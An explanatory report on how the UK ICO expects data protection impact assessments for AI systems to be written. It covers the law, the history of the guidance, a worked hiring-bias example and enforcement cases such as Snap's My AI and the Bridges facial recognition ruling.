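# The UK ICO's approach to data protection impact assessments for AI systems

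## What is a data protection impact assessment, and how did it come to cover AI?

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written risk assessment that an organisation in the United Kingdom must complete before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The duty applies to uses as varied as a hospital's patient records and a council's street cameras, and the law behind it does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). It matters for AI partly because the UK has no AI statute. In its *UK Report November 2026* (2026), Privacy Laws & Business still called the AI Bill "long-promised".

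The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the independent regulator for data protection and freedom of information law. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it responsible for monitoring and enforcing the data protection rules. Until 30 September 2026, it was a "corporation sole", meaning that one person, the Information Commissioner, held all its legal powers. On that date, those powers passed to a new Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members make decisions collectively. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) said in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role and powers stay the same. Paul Arnold leads it as interim chief executive, and the government was still recruiting a chair at the handover. By November 2026, the regulator was publishing as the "Information Commission's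 Office", which keeps the old initials.

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and processing is almost anything an organisation does with it, from collection to deletion. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. An employer that screens job applications with rented software is normally the controller, and the software vendor is often its processor.

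The controller must carry out the DPIA, so the duty applies to many organisations that don't build AI. In *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter calls it a common misconception that only AI developers are covered, and says that a business that buys a tool and uses its output to make decisions about people remains responsible for those decisions. UK data protection law also binds companies with no UK presence if they offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour.

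### The duty in Articles 35 and 36

The duty comes from Article 35 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the domestic version of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which the UK kept after Brexit and has amended since. A controller must carry out the assessment before processing starts if the type of processing is likely to bring a "high risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". In judging this, the controller has to consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the use of new technologies in particular. Article 35 contains no definition of "high risk". It does name three cases that always require a DPIA:

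- under 35(3)(a), systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where decisions with legal or similarly significant effects rest on the result;
- under 35(3)(b), large-scale processing of special categories of data (health, ethnicity, religion and similar sensitive matters) or of data about criminal convictions and offences;
- under 35(3)(c), large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

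The ICO describes the same three cases in *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the chapter of its AI guidance that deals with DPIAs, but it puts them all under Article 35(3)(a). That mistake is harmless, but the chapter also leaves criminal convictions out of the second case, which could mislead a company building, for example, a tool to vet job applicants. The statute is therefore the safer guide to whether a DPIA is needed.

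The three cases are only a minimum. Under Article 35(4), the regulator must publish its own list of processing that requires a DPIA, and under 35(5) it may publish a list of processing that does not. For AI, the ICO lists several operations as likely to be high-risk: using new technologies or existing ones in a novel way, matching data from different sources, "invisible" processing that people do not know about, and tracking location or behaviour. When one of these is combined with a factor such as scoring people, systematic monitoring or large-scale processing, the controller must do a DPIA.

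This leads to the ICO's best-known statement on the subject, that "in the vast majority of cases" the use of AI will require a DPIA. The statement is a judgement, not a survey finding, and it rests on what AI systems typically do, which is evaluate or score people, often in large numbers, with fairly new technology. The argument from novelty has presumably weakened with time, though the same chapter still describes AI adoption as being in "its initial stages". But the first of the statutory cases, automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions, depends neither on novelty nor on what counts as AI. As the ICO points out in *About this guidance*, data protection law does not use the term "AI", so no legal obligation depends on its definition. A simple regression model that decides who gets a loan can therefore need a DPIA, and no system needs one if it handles no personal data, however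 complex it is.

The ICO accepts that some uses of AI fall below the threshold for a DPIA, and wants each controller to decide case by case. A controller that decides against a DPIA must still document why. This requirement is not in Article 35, but seems to rest on the accountability principle, under which a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. An organisation using AI on personal data should therefore always have either a full DPIA or a written explanation of why it did not need one.

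Under Article 35(7) a DPIA must contain at least four things:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks.

The controller must also take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people whose data it will use or of their representatives. It must review the processing against the DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. One DPIA can cover a set of similar operations with similar risks. A controller whose processing rests on a legal obligation or a public task needs no separate DPIA if it has already done one within a general impact assessment that domestic law requires.

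Article 35 is not quite consistent about what the controller is assessing. Paragraph 1 refers to the impact "on the protection of personal data", while paragraph 7 refers to risks to "rights and freedoms", which sounds much wider. The guide *Data protection impact assessments*, on Northern Ireland's official business advice site, takes the wider reading and tells businesses to consider "any significant social or economic disadvantage" as well as compliance risks. Much of the later argument about AI is over how far that wider reading can extend.

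Under Article 36, if a high risk remains after the planned safeguards and the controller cannot sufficiently reduce it, the controller must consult the ICO before starting the processing. This step is called prior consultation. If the ICO thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks in complex cases. The law does not require zero risk, and the ICO calls a "zero tolerance" approach unrealistic.

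### How the guidance developed

The ICO was writing about AI well before it had any guidance on DPIAs for AI. It published a report on big data in 2014 and an updated edition covering AI and machine learning in 2017. The DPIA material grew out of a framework for the ICO's own staff to use when auditing AI systems. The ICO was developing this framework in 2019 and invited comments through a series of blog posts. On 23 October that year Simon Reader, a senior policy officer at the ICO, wrote the post on DPIAs.

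Reader (2019), in *Data Protection Impact Assessments and AI*, argued that AI would "usually" trigger the legal requirement for a DPIA. He described the law loosely, listing "innovative technological solutions" and the expected denial of a service among the cases in which the GDPR itself requires a DPIA, although neither is one of the three in Article 35(3). Still, much of today's guidance already appears in his post, some of it almost word for word. Reader suggested keeping two versions of a DPIA for complex systems, one technical and one that ordinary people can follow, and treating the assessment as a "live" document. He also wrote that AI could threaten more than privacy, since a model might reproduce historic discrimination or restrict someone's freedom of expression. The ICO's wide reading of "rights and freedoms" therefore dates from the start and was not a later response to pressure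 from the debate on AI bias.

The post's "usually" became "the vast majority" in the current text. Reader had also said that a system's "proven ability" to fulfil a specific and legitimate purpose should drive its deployment. The ICO now asks the organisation to show that it has a real problem to solve and to explain why AI is a sensible way to solve it, which is arguably an easier standard for an untested system to meet.

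The ICO published the first edition of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* at the end of July 2020. The foreword, reproduced in the 31 July blog post *UK ICO* (Dissent, 2020), described AI as shifting the processing of personal data to complex systems "with often opaque approaches and algorithms". Two months earlier, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which addresses that opacity. The two documents are meant to complement each other.

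The guidance was one of three products of the audit framework, along with tools and procedures for the ICO's own investigators and a toolkit for organisations that want to check their own AI systems. This AI and data protection risk toolkit took longer. The ICO released an alpha version in March 2021, a beta in July 2021 and version 1.0 in May 2022.

The ICO updated its *Guidance on AI and data protection* on 15 March 2023. It explained there that UK industry had asked it to clarify what fairness requires of AI, and that it had promised in its strategic plan, ICO25, to help organisations adopt new technologies while protecting people and vulnerable groups. It also presented the update as support for the government's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, including the plan to embed fairness in it. The ICO rearranged the guidance around the principles of data protection law and added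 chapters on transparency and fairness, with an annex on how unfairness can enter at each stage of an AI system's life. It also expanded the existing chapter on accountability with material on what a DPIA should include. The law firm Stevens & Bolton noted in *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection* that the new text was more specific about this.

### Legal standing, and the code still to come

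The ICO's guidance is not binding in itself, and the ICO says it "is not a statutory code". The ICO uses "must" for what it believes the law requires and "should" for good practice. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the good practice if they comply with the law another way. Even the "must" passages are the ICO's interpretation of the law, which a court could reject.

Ignoring the guidance has consequences, though. ICO auditors use it as a basis for their work, which can include on-site tests, interviews and sometimes recovering and analysing the AI system itself. An organisation that has not followed the guidance will have to explain to them why its own approach is lawful. The ICO has also gained powers since it wrote the guidance. In February 2026 it explained that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets it request technical reports and compel witnesses to attend interviews.

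Skipping a required DPIA breaches Article 35 itself, whatever the status of the guidance. The maximum fine is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The higher maximum of £17.5 million or 4%, which Arnold & Porter give for AI-related breaches in general, is the upper tier of UK GDPR penalties and applies to infringements such as breaching the data protection principles.

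The 2025 Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, has also made the AI guidance look dated. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. By January 2026 the ICO had marked the guidance as "under review" because of the Act. Biometric Update reported the same month, in *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*, that the ICO's strategy included updating the guidance. In July 2026 the DPIA chapter still gave 15 March 2023 as its latest revision.

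Meanwhile, the ICO has been working on a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making (ADM), which will have more legal force. ADM means decisions with legal or similarly significant effects made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO first promised the code in its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it expected to publish the code within a year and to cover explainability, bias and redress. In March 2026, the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* reported that preparation was under way but that the government was still drafting the regulations that would require the code. The government made those regulations on 16 April and they came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. They require the ICO to prepare a code on the use of personal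 data in developing and using AI and ADM, with a compulsory section on children's data, but place no new duties on businesses.

Accounts of the code's legal force differ, but they can be reconciled. The minister, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee in April that it would be non-binding guidance, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Arnold & Porter call it "a materially different order of obligation" from such guidance, and expect it to have the same weight as the ICO's existing statutory codes on children's data and data sharing. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, as originally passed, breaching those codes does not in itself make anyone liable, but they are admissible in evidence and a court must take any relevant provision into account. Part 5 of the Act requires the regulator to do the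 same when it carries out its functions. If the new code works the same way, an organisation could still depart from it, but courts would have to consider its relevant provisions, whereas they are free to ignore the 2023 guidance.

The code has been delayed. *ICO response to government on safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), dated 29 May, listed developing it as work for 2026/27, and in August Arnold & Porter did not expect it to take effect before 2027. The ICO consulted from 31 March to 29 May 2026 on draft ADM guidance, which is meant to feed into parts of the code, and a final version was expected that summer. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's report on AI in online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming and said the report's findings "will inform" the code. The March 2023 text therefore remains the ICO's main guidance for an organisation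 writing a DPIA for an AI system at the end of 2026.

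## What does the ICO ask an AI assessment to contain?

Article 35(7) briefly sets out the four parts of a DPIA. In the accountability chapter of its 2023 guidance, the ICO turns them into practical questions about an AI system, and wants the controller to start on them at the earliest stage of a project. Suppose an employer is thinking of renting a tool that scores job applications and draws up a shortlist. Before it signs the contract, it can still pick another supplier or keep its human screeners, whereas a DPIA done a year later would mostly justify a decision it had already made.

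A panel of experienced staff first judges whether each of 1,000 past applicants, 600 men and 400 women, was qualified. The employer then tries the tool on their applications. This trial uses personal data, so the employer should write a first version of the DPIA before it starts and a fuller one when it has the results.

### Describing and justifying the system

Like any DPIA, an AI assessment describes details such as the source and sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. For AI, the ICO also wants the controller to identify the stages at which the system's output may affect someone, and to explain any margin of error that could make the processing unfair. The controller has to state the intended outcome for individuals or wider society as well as for itself.

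The supplier will hold much of this information. The ICO lets a controller reproduce a flow diagram from a processor's manual, for instance, but warns against copying large sections of the processor's literature. The employer and supplier should also check whether they are joint controllers, who decide together why and how to use the data. The ICO's auditors have an internal AI checklist, separate from the public toolkit, that divides many tasks between the "buyer" and the "builder" of a system. Among other things, the auditors check whether builders actively help buyers update their DPIAs.

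Data flows are harder to describe in advance for AI agents, which choose many of their own steps. The ICO is still working out what it expects assessments of agents to contain. On 8 October it opened a call for evidence that covers logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The responses will inform the statutory code.

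Next, the DPIA should show that the controller considered less risky ways to achieve the same purpose, and why it did not choose them. The employer's alternatives might include its existing screeners or a simple check for a required licence. The employer must also weigh its interest in using AI against the risks to applicants, including harm from bias or inaccuracy, and ask whether applicants would reasonably expect an AI system to screen them. The DPIA should also record any trade-offs, such as collecting more data about each applicant to make the scores more accurate.

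Where AI replaces or supports human judgement, the ICO suggests documenting how the project might compare human and algorithmic accuracy. This is good advice, but an overall accuracy figure can mislead if error rates differ between groups. Suppose an employer's screeners miss a third of qualified applicants, among men and women alike. In a trial, an AI tool also misses a third, 100 out of 300. But it misses a quarter of the 200 qualified men and half of the 100 qualified women, so replacing the screeners with it would help qualified men and harm qualified women.

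The controller must, where appropriate, consult the people whose data it will use, its own internal stakeholders and any processor. Article 35 mentions only the people whose data will be used and the data protection officer. The ICO also recommends talking to independent experts and to people with lived experience of the setting. A controller can decline to consult the public if it can show that doing so would compromise commercial confidentiality, undermine security, or be disproportionate or impracticable. These exceptions are broad, and a company buying a supplier's secret scoring model could easily cite commercial confidentiality.

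### Where bias enters

The ICO asks controllers to consider two kinds of harm from biased systems. Allocative harm comes from decisions about who gets goods and opportunities, as when a recruitment tool rates disproportionately few women as suitable. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a group's subordination, for example by stereotyping or demeaning its members. The ICO's example is an image recognition system that puts racist labels on someone's holiday photos. This harm is easy to leave out of a risk table because the person may lose no money or opportunity.

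The fairness principle is the legal basis for including these harms. In *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), the ICO interprets fairness as covering both how an organisation processes data and the outcome for people. On this reading, any AI processing that leads to unjust discrimination violates the principle, whatever else equality law may require. Critics dispute whether data protection law should extend that far, but under the current guidance a DPIA that covers only security and privacy notices is incomplete.

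The ICO also expects a system that infers things about people to be "sufficiently statistically accurate". Statistical accuracy means how often a system's output is correct, and is separate from the legal principle that personal data must be accurate and up to date. The hiring trial shows that an accuracy figure can say little about bias. The tool shortlists 150 of the 200 qualified men but only 50 of the 100 qualified women, along with 30 unqualified men and 10 unqualified women. Yet it is right about 86.7% of men and 85% of women, and 83.3% of the people it shortlists in each group are qualified. A supplier could truthfully cite either comparison as evidence of equal treatment.

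Yet the tool rejects 25% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women. The accuracy figures hide this because most applicants are unqualified, and rejecting them counts as a correct decision. Rejections make up 290 of the tool's 340 correct decisions about women. The employer therefore has to choose a measure that reflects the harm it is worried about, which here is losing a fair chance at a job. All of these figures also depend on the panel's judgement being correct. If the panel undervalued some women's experience, the true gap could be wider.

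Most of the ICO's suggestions for finding and reducing such problems are in Annex A of its guidance, which covers fairness in the AI lifecycle. The annex takes up about 30 of the document's roughly 140 pages and sets out organisational and technical measures. These are good practice, so an employer could deal with the gap in some other way but would still have to explain how its processing was fair.

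### Explanations and the human in the decision

A DPIA has to describe a complex model to people who may know nothing about machine learning. The ICO still recommends writing two versions of the assessment, one technical and one in plain language, as Reader proposed in 2019, though the law does not require two. The plain version explains how the input data relates to the outputs that affect people. It also makes consultation possible, since people can't comment usefully on a system they don't understand.

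In its fairness chapter, the ICO distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using a system, from outcome-based ones, which give the reasoning behind a particular decision in everyday language. It leaves the detail to *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, the guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. That guidance includes a fairness explanation, which can cover the dataset, the design, the outcomes and the way staff use the system. For the employer, explaining the design would not be enough if the outcomes for women were still poor.

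The DPIA should also record how far humans are involved in a decision and at what stage. This record has mattered more since 5 February 2026 because it helps determine which rules apply. On that date, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which had generally prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new framework as more permissive and led by safeguards. Article 22A defines automated decision-making, and 22B restricts it where it relies on special category data. Article 22C lists the safeguards, and 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation. The 2023 fairness chapter still describes the old Article 22, so controllers should not rely on it for this point.

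The ICO's reading of the new articles is still a draft. In July 2026 the ICO's *Technology* list of planned guidance gave winter 2026 as the publication date. According to the draft, in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision has meaningful human involvement if a person:

- reviews it at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- is able to influence the outcome;
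- has the discretion and authority to change it;
- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- takes the relevant data and factors into account.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Checking only a sample does not count as human involvement, because nobody looks at the other cases. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. The reviewer must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

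In the hiring example, recruiters read the 240 applications that the tool shortlists and interview the best candidates. That may well be meaningful involvement for those 240 people, but nobody reads the other 760 applications, so those rejections are solely automated. The ICO lists "e-recruiting practices without meaningful human involvement" as an example of a significant effect, so Article 22C would apply to the 760 rejected applicants even if the employer sincerely described its hiring as human-led.

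Many organisations could be in this position. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, puts ADM use at only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data in 2024. The ICO infers that many automated systems keep some human involvement. But the figure is self-reported, and the ICO observes that many businesses classify their systems as "decision support". It also found that oversight varies widely among organisations using AI. Some of these decision support systems would presumably fail the five criteria, which would make the true share higher.

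*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit framework, lists "mystery shopping" as one option for testing whether reviewers exercise judgement. The organisation uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

When a decision counts as ADM, the person has rights that the DPIA should plan for. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) quotes the four in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. Human intervention is a review that the person requests after the decision, so it can't retrospectively turn an automated decision into a human one. The information must be about the person's own case, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. A rejected job applicant, for example, would need to know which factors counted against her. Before buying a tool, the employer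 should therefore check that it can produce an audit trail of the main decision points, because adding one later may be impossible. The employer would normally have one month to respond to a challenge.

### What the risk toolkit adds

The AI and data protection risk toolkit is a spreadsheet that organisations can download and edit. UKAuthority's *ICO unveils AI data protection risk toolkit* describes version 1.0 as following a project through four stages: deciding what the business needs and designing the system, gathering and preparing the data, training and testing the model, and deploying and monitoring it. It covers ten risk areas, most of which match UK GDPR principles such as fairness, transparency and purpose limitation. For each risk, the user summarises an assessment, reads guidance on controls and works through practical steps, with space to record the action taken, its owner, its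 status and a completion date. The steps carry the same "must" and "should" labels as the guidance, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft lists a third, "could", for optional good practice.

*Here's a great toolkit for artificial intelligence (AI) governance within your organisation*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reproduces a row on opacity from an early draft. The risk is that an organisation fails to update its privacy information or check whether it works, so that the processing becomes opaque and breaches Articles 13 and 14, the duties to tell people how it uses their data. According to the next column, AI makes this worse because complex systems can leave people unable to know what happens to their data. The practical steps include telling people what is likely to happen, if the purposes are unclear at first, and setting up a process to inform them before any new use begins.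 Our employer might make its head of recruitment the owner and set a date for a new applicant notice. This would not give a rejected applicant the reasons, so the employer would need a separate entry for that.

For bias, the IT firm Shadowcat lists steps such as checking that training data is representative and does not reflect past discrimination, using several people to label data, and testing whether outcomes are similar across demographic groups. Shadowcat paraphrases the toolkit and also cites Annex A, so its list is not a reliable guide to the exact wording or to which steps are legally required. For the hiring tool, the employer could use a row on bias to record the risk that qualified women lose job opportunities, with past hiring decisions in the training data as a possible cause. The main practical step would be to compare rejection rates for qualified men and women. The employer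 would then enter its score, the changes it wants from the supplier and the person responsible for getting them.

Completed rows like these can go into the DPIA's sections on risks and measures. The toolkit can't replace the DPIA, as Shadowcat also tells businesses, because the rows don't provide a systematic description of the processing or an argument that it is necessary. The opacity row needs some rewriting first because it lists a breach of Articles 13 and 14 as the risk, whereas a DPIA has to describe how the breach affects people. For example, an applicant might never learn that she could challenge her rejection.

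### From risk score to decision

The ICO tells controllers to give each risk a score or level based on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, but it sets no numerical cut-off for a high risk. In the hiring example, the employer should score the risk as high. The harm is serious because people lose a chance at a livelihood. It is also likely, since half of the qualified women in the trial were rejected. With 300 qualified applicants, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of this size.

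The employer then looks for ways to reduce the gap. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), another part of the draft ADM guidance, suggests adjusting thresholds, retraining the model or adding human oversight. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) also suggests asking developers about their own bias testing. Lowering the pass mark only for women might close the gap, but the employer would first need advice on the Equality Act 2010 because this would treat applicants differently based on their sex. Suppose instead that the supplier retrains the model, and the employer lowers the pass mark for everyone and repeats the trial. The results below are also invented.

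| | Men, first trial | Women, first trial | Men, second trial | Women, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 150 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 170 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 30 of 400 | 10 of 300 | 60 of 400 | 30 of 300 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 25% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 85% | 85% | 87.5% |

Overall accuracy is 86% in both trials, but the number of qualified women rejected has fallen from 50 to 20. However, recruiters now have to read 340 applications instead of 240, and more of them come from unqualified people. The DPIA should record trade-offs like this and the reasons for accepting them.

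Testing for bias may require more personal data. The employer could not have found the gap without knowing applicants' sex and having a panel assess them all. Testing for racial or disability bias would mean using data on ethnicity or health, which, unlike sex, is special category data. The employer would need a lawful condition for using it, and would have to enter that condition and the added risks in the DPIA. In its draft ADM guidance, the ICO suggests deleting special category data before profiling if the organisation does not require it. The employer can follow this suggestion and still test for bias by keeping the monitoring data separate and never feeding it to the tool that scores applicants.

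The residual risk is the risk that remains. Its severity has not changed, but wrongful rejection is now less likely, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap of five percentage points in a trial of this size. The employer might reasonably score the risk as medium, accept it and go ahead without consulting the ICO. It would still have to provide the Article 22C safeguards, because 660 applicants would get an automated rejection. Similar rates for men and women also do not make every decision fair. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that what is true of a large group may not hold for an individual, and the tool still rejects 50 qualified people.

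If the supplier had refused to change the model and the employer had found no other way to narrow the gap, the residual risk would have stayed high, and the employer would have had to either abandon the tool or consult the ICO before using it. Even then, the ICO's wording leaves some doubt about whether consultation is required. One passage requires it where there is a residual high risk "to individuals", and another where the high risk is to their "data protection rights". Losing a job opportunity clearly fits the first description, but fits the second only if data protection rights include a right to fair outcomes. Article 36 contains no such limit, so it is safer to follow the wider version. The employer also scores the risk itself, and a medium score would let it avoid a consultation that could delay the project.

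To conclude the DPIA, the employer records whether it has eliminated, reduced or accepted each risk, any further measures it plans, the overall residual risk, its data protection officer's opinion and whether it needs to consult the ICO. It then has to keep the document up to date. The ICO's examples of changes to watch for include shifts in the make-up of the population and people changing their behaviour in response to the system. Applicants might learn which phrases the tool rewards, and those who can pay for coaching would learn first. SCL describes considering monthly bias reviews as good practice in recruitment. If human reviewers regularly overturn the tool's rejections when applicants challenge them, the ICO regards that as a possible sign of a fault in the system, which the employer may need to fix for all applicants, not only those who complained.

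## What has been found when these assessments were checked?

Article 35 doesn't require a controller to publish its DPIA or send it to anyone. The ICO usually sees one only if the controller consults it about a high residual risk, volunteers the document, or has to hand it over in an investigation or audit. Much of the public evidence about AI assessments therefore comes from a few disputes and from organisations that agreed to let the ICO look at theirs.

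### Snap's five versions

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched the chatbot My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all its UK users on 19 April. The chatbot runs on technology from OpenAI. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). In the weeks before the wider launch, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

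*Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the ICO's difficulty in getting the DPIA from Snap. Snap had asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after My AI launched to all users. When the ICO then asked for the DPIA, Snap declined because it was a "live document", although the ICO advises that every DPIA should be one. On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice, a formal legal demand, and by 5 June it had unredacted copies of four versions.

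On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It proposed to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had a DPIA that the ICO had confirmed as compliant. Snap sent a fifth version on 22 November, less than seven weeks later. The main differences follow the four parts of Article 35(7):

| Part of the DPIA | Four versions, February to May 2023 | Fifth version, November 2023 |
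|---|---|---|
| Description | Unclear about advertising, retention periods and special category data; no user numbers | Step-by-step account of what Snap shares with OpenAI and with Microsoft, its advertising processor; retention periods and user numbers |
| Necessity and proportionality | Did not properly consider how generative AI might change what people share | Considers whether people tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine |
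| Risks | One-word ratings without reasons | Reasons for the likelihood and severity of seven risks, and a separate assessment for users aged 13 to 17 |
| Measures | No extra measures for teenagers in the first two versions; unexplained references to internal policies | Measures for each risk, their expected effect, and the alternatives Snap rejected |

The separate assessment for teenagers covered the risk that My AI might show them unsuitable content, including advertisements. Snap rated it "probable", "significant" and "high" before any safeguards, and "medium" after them. The safeguards included telling OpenAI's model the user's age bracket so that it would answer accordingly, and letting parents see whether their child used My AI. In the earlier versions, Snap gave the ratings for teenagers without showing how it had reached them.

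Some of the earlier text was also out of date. The first three versions relied on a warning not to share sensitive information, which appeared in the notice people saw when they first used My AI. Snap later moved the warning to a support page without explaining why, although there was evidence that users were sharing such information. It changed the notice again in December 2023, and the ICO was then satisfied that the DPIA matched what users saw.

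The fifth version of Snap's assessment passed because its description and analysis were much deeper. The ICO did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were right, including its view that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. It also made no finding on Snap's practice of keeping conversations for the lifetime of an account unless the user deleted them, and did not assess whether Snap had a lawful basis for its processing.

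Snap's list of risks began with "biased, inappropriate, potentially harmful or misleading responses", but the ICO's decision doesn't discuss how well Snap had assessed that risk. The ICO gave more attention to opacity, looking at how Snap had assessed the risk that teenagers would not understand what My AI did with their data. Snap rated this risk as high before its safeguards and low afterwards. The ICO also interpreted "rights and freedoms" broadly, as people's general rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, and cited a 2023 amendment to the UK GDPR in support.

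Article 36 requires prior consultation with the ICO when a DPIA "indicates" a high risk. All four early versions of Snap's DPIA gave the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted", yet Snap had not consulted the ICO. Snap said the "high" rating was a recording error. In a witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had settled on "medium" at meetings in February 2023 and that nobody had noticed the mistake in the later versions. The ICO observed that Snap had also called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and found no breach of Article 36. That seems generous, since all four versions had indicated a high risk.

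The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an enforcement notice, a fine or a final finding on whether the early versions had breached Article 35. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told industry to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. Snap, however, had offered My AI for almost nine months before it had a DPIA that the ICO accepted. The investigation did lead to a much better assessment and a new notice for users. By February 2024 parents could also switch My AI off on a teenager's account, although Snap might have added this control anyway.

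### Facial recognition in a school canteen and on the street

Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils, had no DPIA when it switched its canteen payments from fingerprints to facial recognition in March 2023. According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the school assumed that pupils consented unless their parents opted out, which is not valid consent, and most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. The school had not consulted its data protection officer, the parents or the pupils beforehand. The ICO believed that the officer would have spotted many of the problems.

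The school completed a DPIA in November 2023 and asked pupils for explicit consent. Its data protection officer, who considered the processing high-risk, sent the DPIA to the ICO in January 2024. The ICO responded with a reprimand, a formal finding of a breach that carries no fine, for the earlier lack of a DPIA. It also made non-binding recommendations that the school amend the new DPIA to consider whether cashless catering was necessary and proportionate, and to address "specific, additional risks such as bias and discrimination".

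The Court of Appeal examined a police DPIA in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and immediately deleted the data if there was no match. With support from the campaign group Liberty, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the police's use of the technology. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds on appeal.

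The police DPIA came under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the law enforcement equivalent of Article 35. The Court of Appeal rejected some criticisms of it, since the police had acknowledged that they would scan large numbers of people and that the right to private life was relevant. But the police had concluded that their use of the system would respect that right. The court disagreed, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The police had therefore not properly assessed the risks or planned measures against them. The court was stricter than the ICO later was with Snap, because it found the DPIA inadequate over a legal error on an issue the police had considered.

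The ICO, which had joined the case, also argued that the DPIA ignored possible racial and gender bias. The court said this argument fell outside the ground of appeal and did not rule on it, so *Bridges* does not establish that a DPIA must cover bias.

Instead, the court dealt with bias under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. There was no evidence that this software was biased, but the police had breached the duty by never trying to find out. The supplier would not disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court thought that understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their duty. Having an officer check each match was not enough either, partly because people also misidentify faces.

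In their defence, the police had cited an officer's review of 290 alerts, which found that 66% of the 188 alerts for men and 82% of the 102 for women were false. Many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlists, and the officer saw no sign of bias. The court replied that nobody could test for bias without knowing who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert, and the police had deleted that data to protect people's privacy. A DPIA that considered bias could have identified this conflict between privacy and testing early and proposed a solution, for example a separate test with volunteers.

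The court granted a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was the only remedy needed.

### The recruitment audits

The ICO has looked at a wider group of DPIAs in recruitment. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO left out tools that used biometric data or generative AI. It reviewed policies and technical documents and interviewed staff.

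According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), most of the companies audited had completed a DPIA before they used their tool on personal data. Some had written theirs afterwards or just before the audit. The DPIAs usually covered the purpose of the processing, the data fields and the safeguards. But "in many cases" they lacked a detailed map of data flows, a meaningful assessment of necessity and proportionality, or any consideration of alternatives that used less data. Article 35(7) requires an assessment of necessity and proportionality, and a company can hardly show that its processing is necessary without considering alternatives. The ICO gives no counts, so the share of DPIAs with these gaps is unknown.

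Almost none of the companies had asked the public for its views, and most had not regularly reviewed their DPIAs after launch. One maker of game-based tests had marked several questions "N/A" or left them unfinished, and had described risks to itself instead of to candidates. It had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

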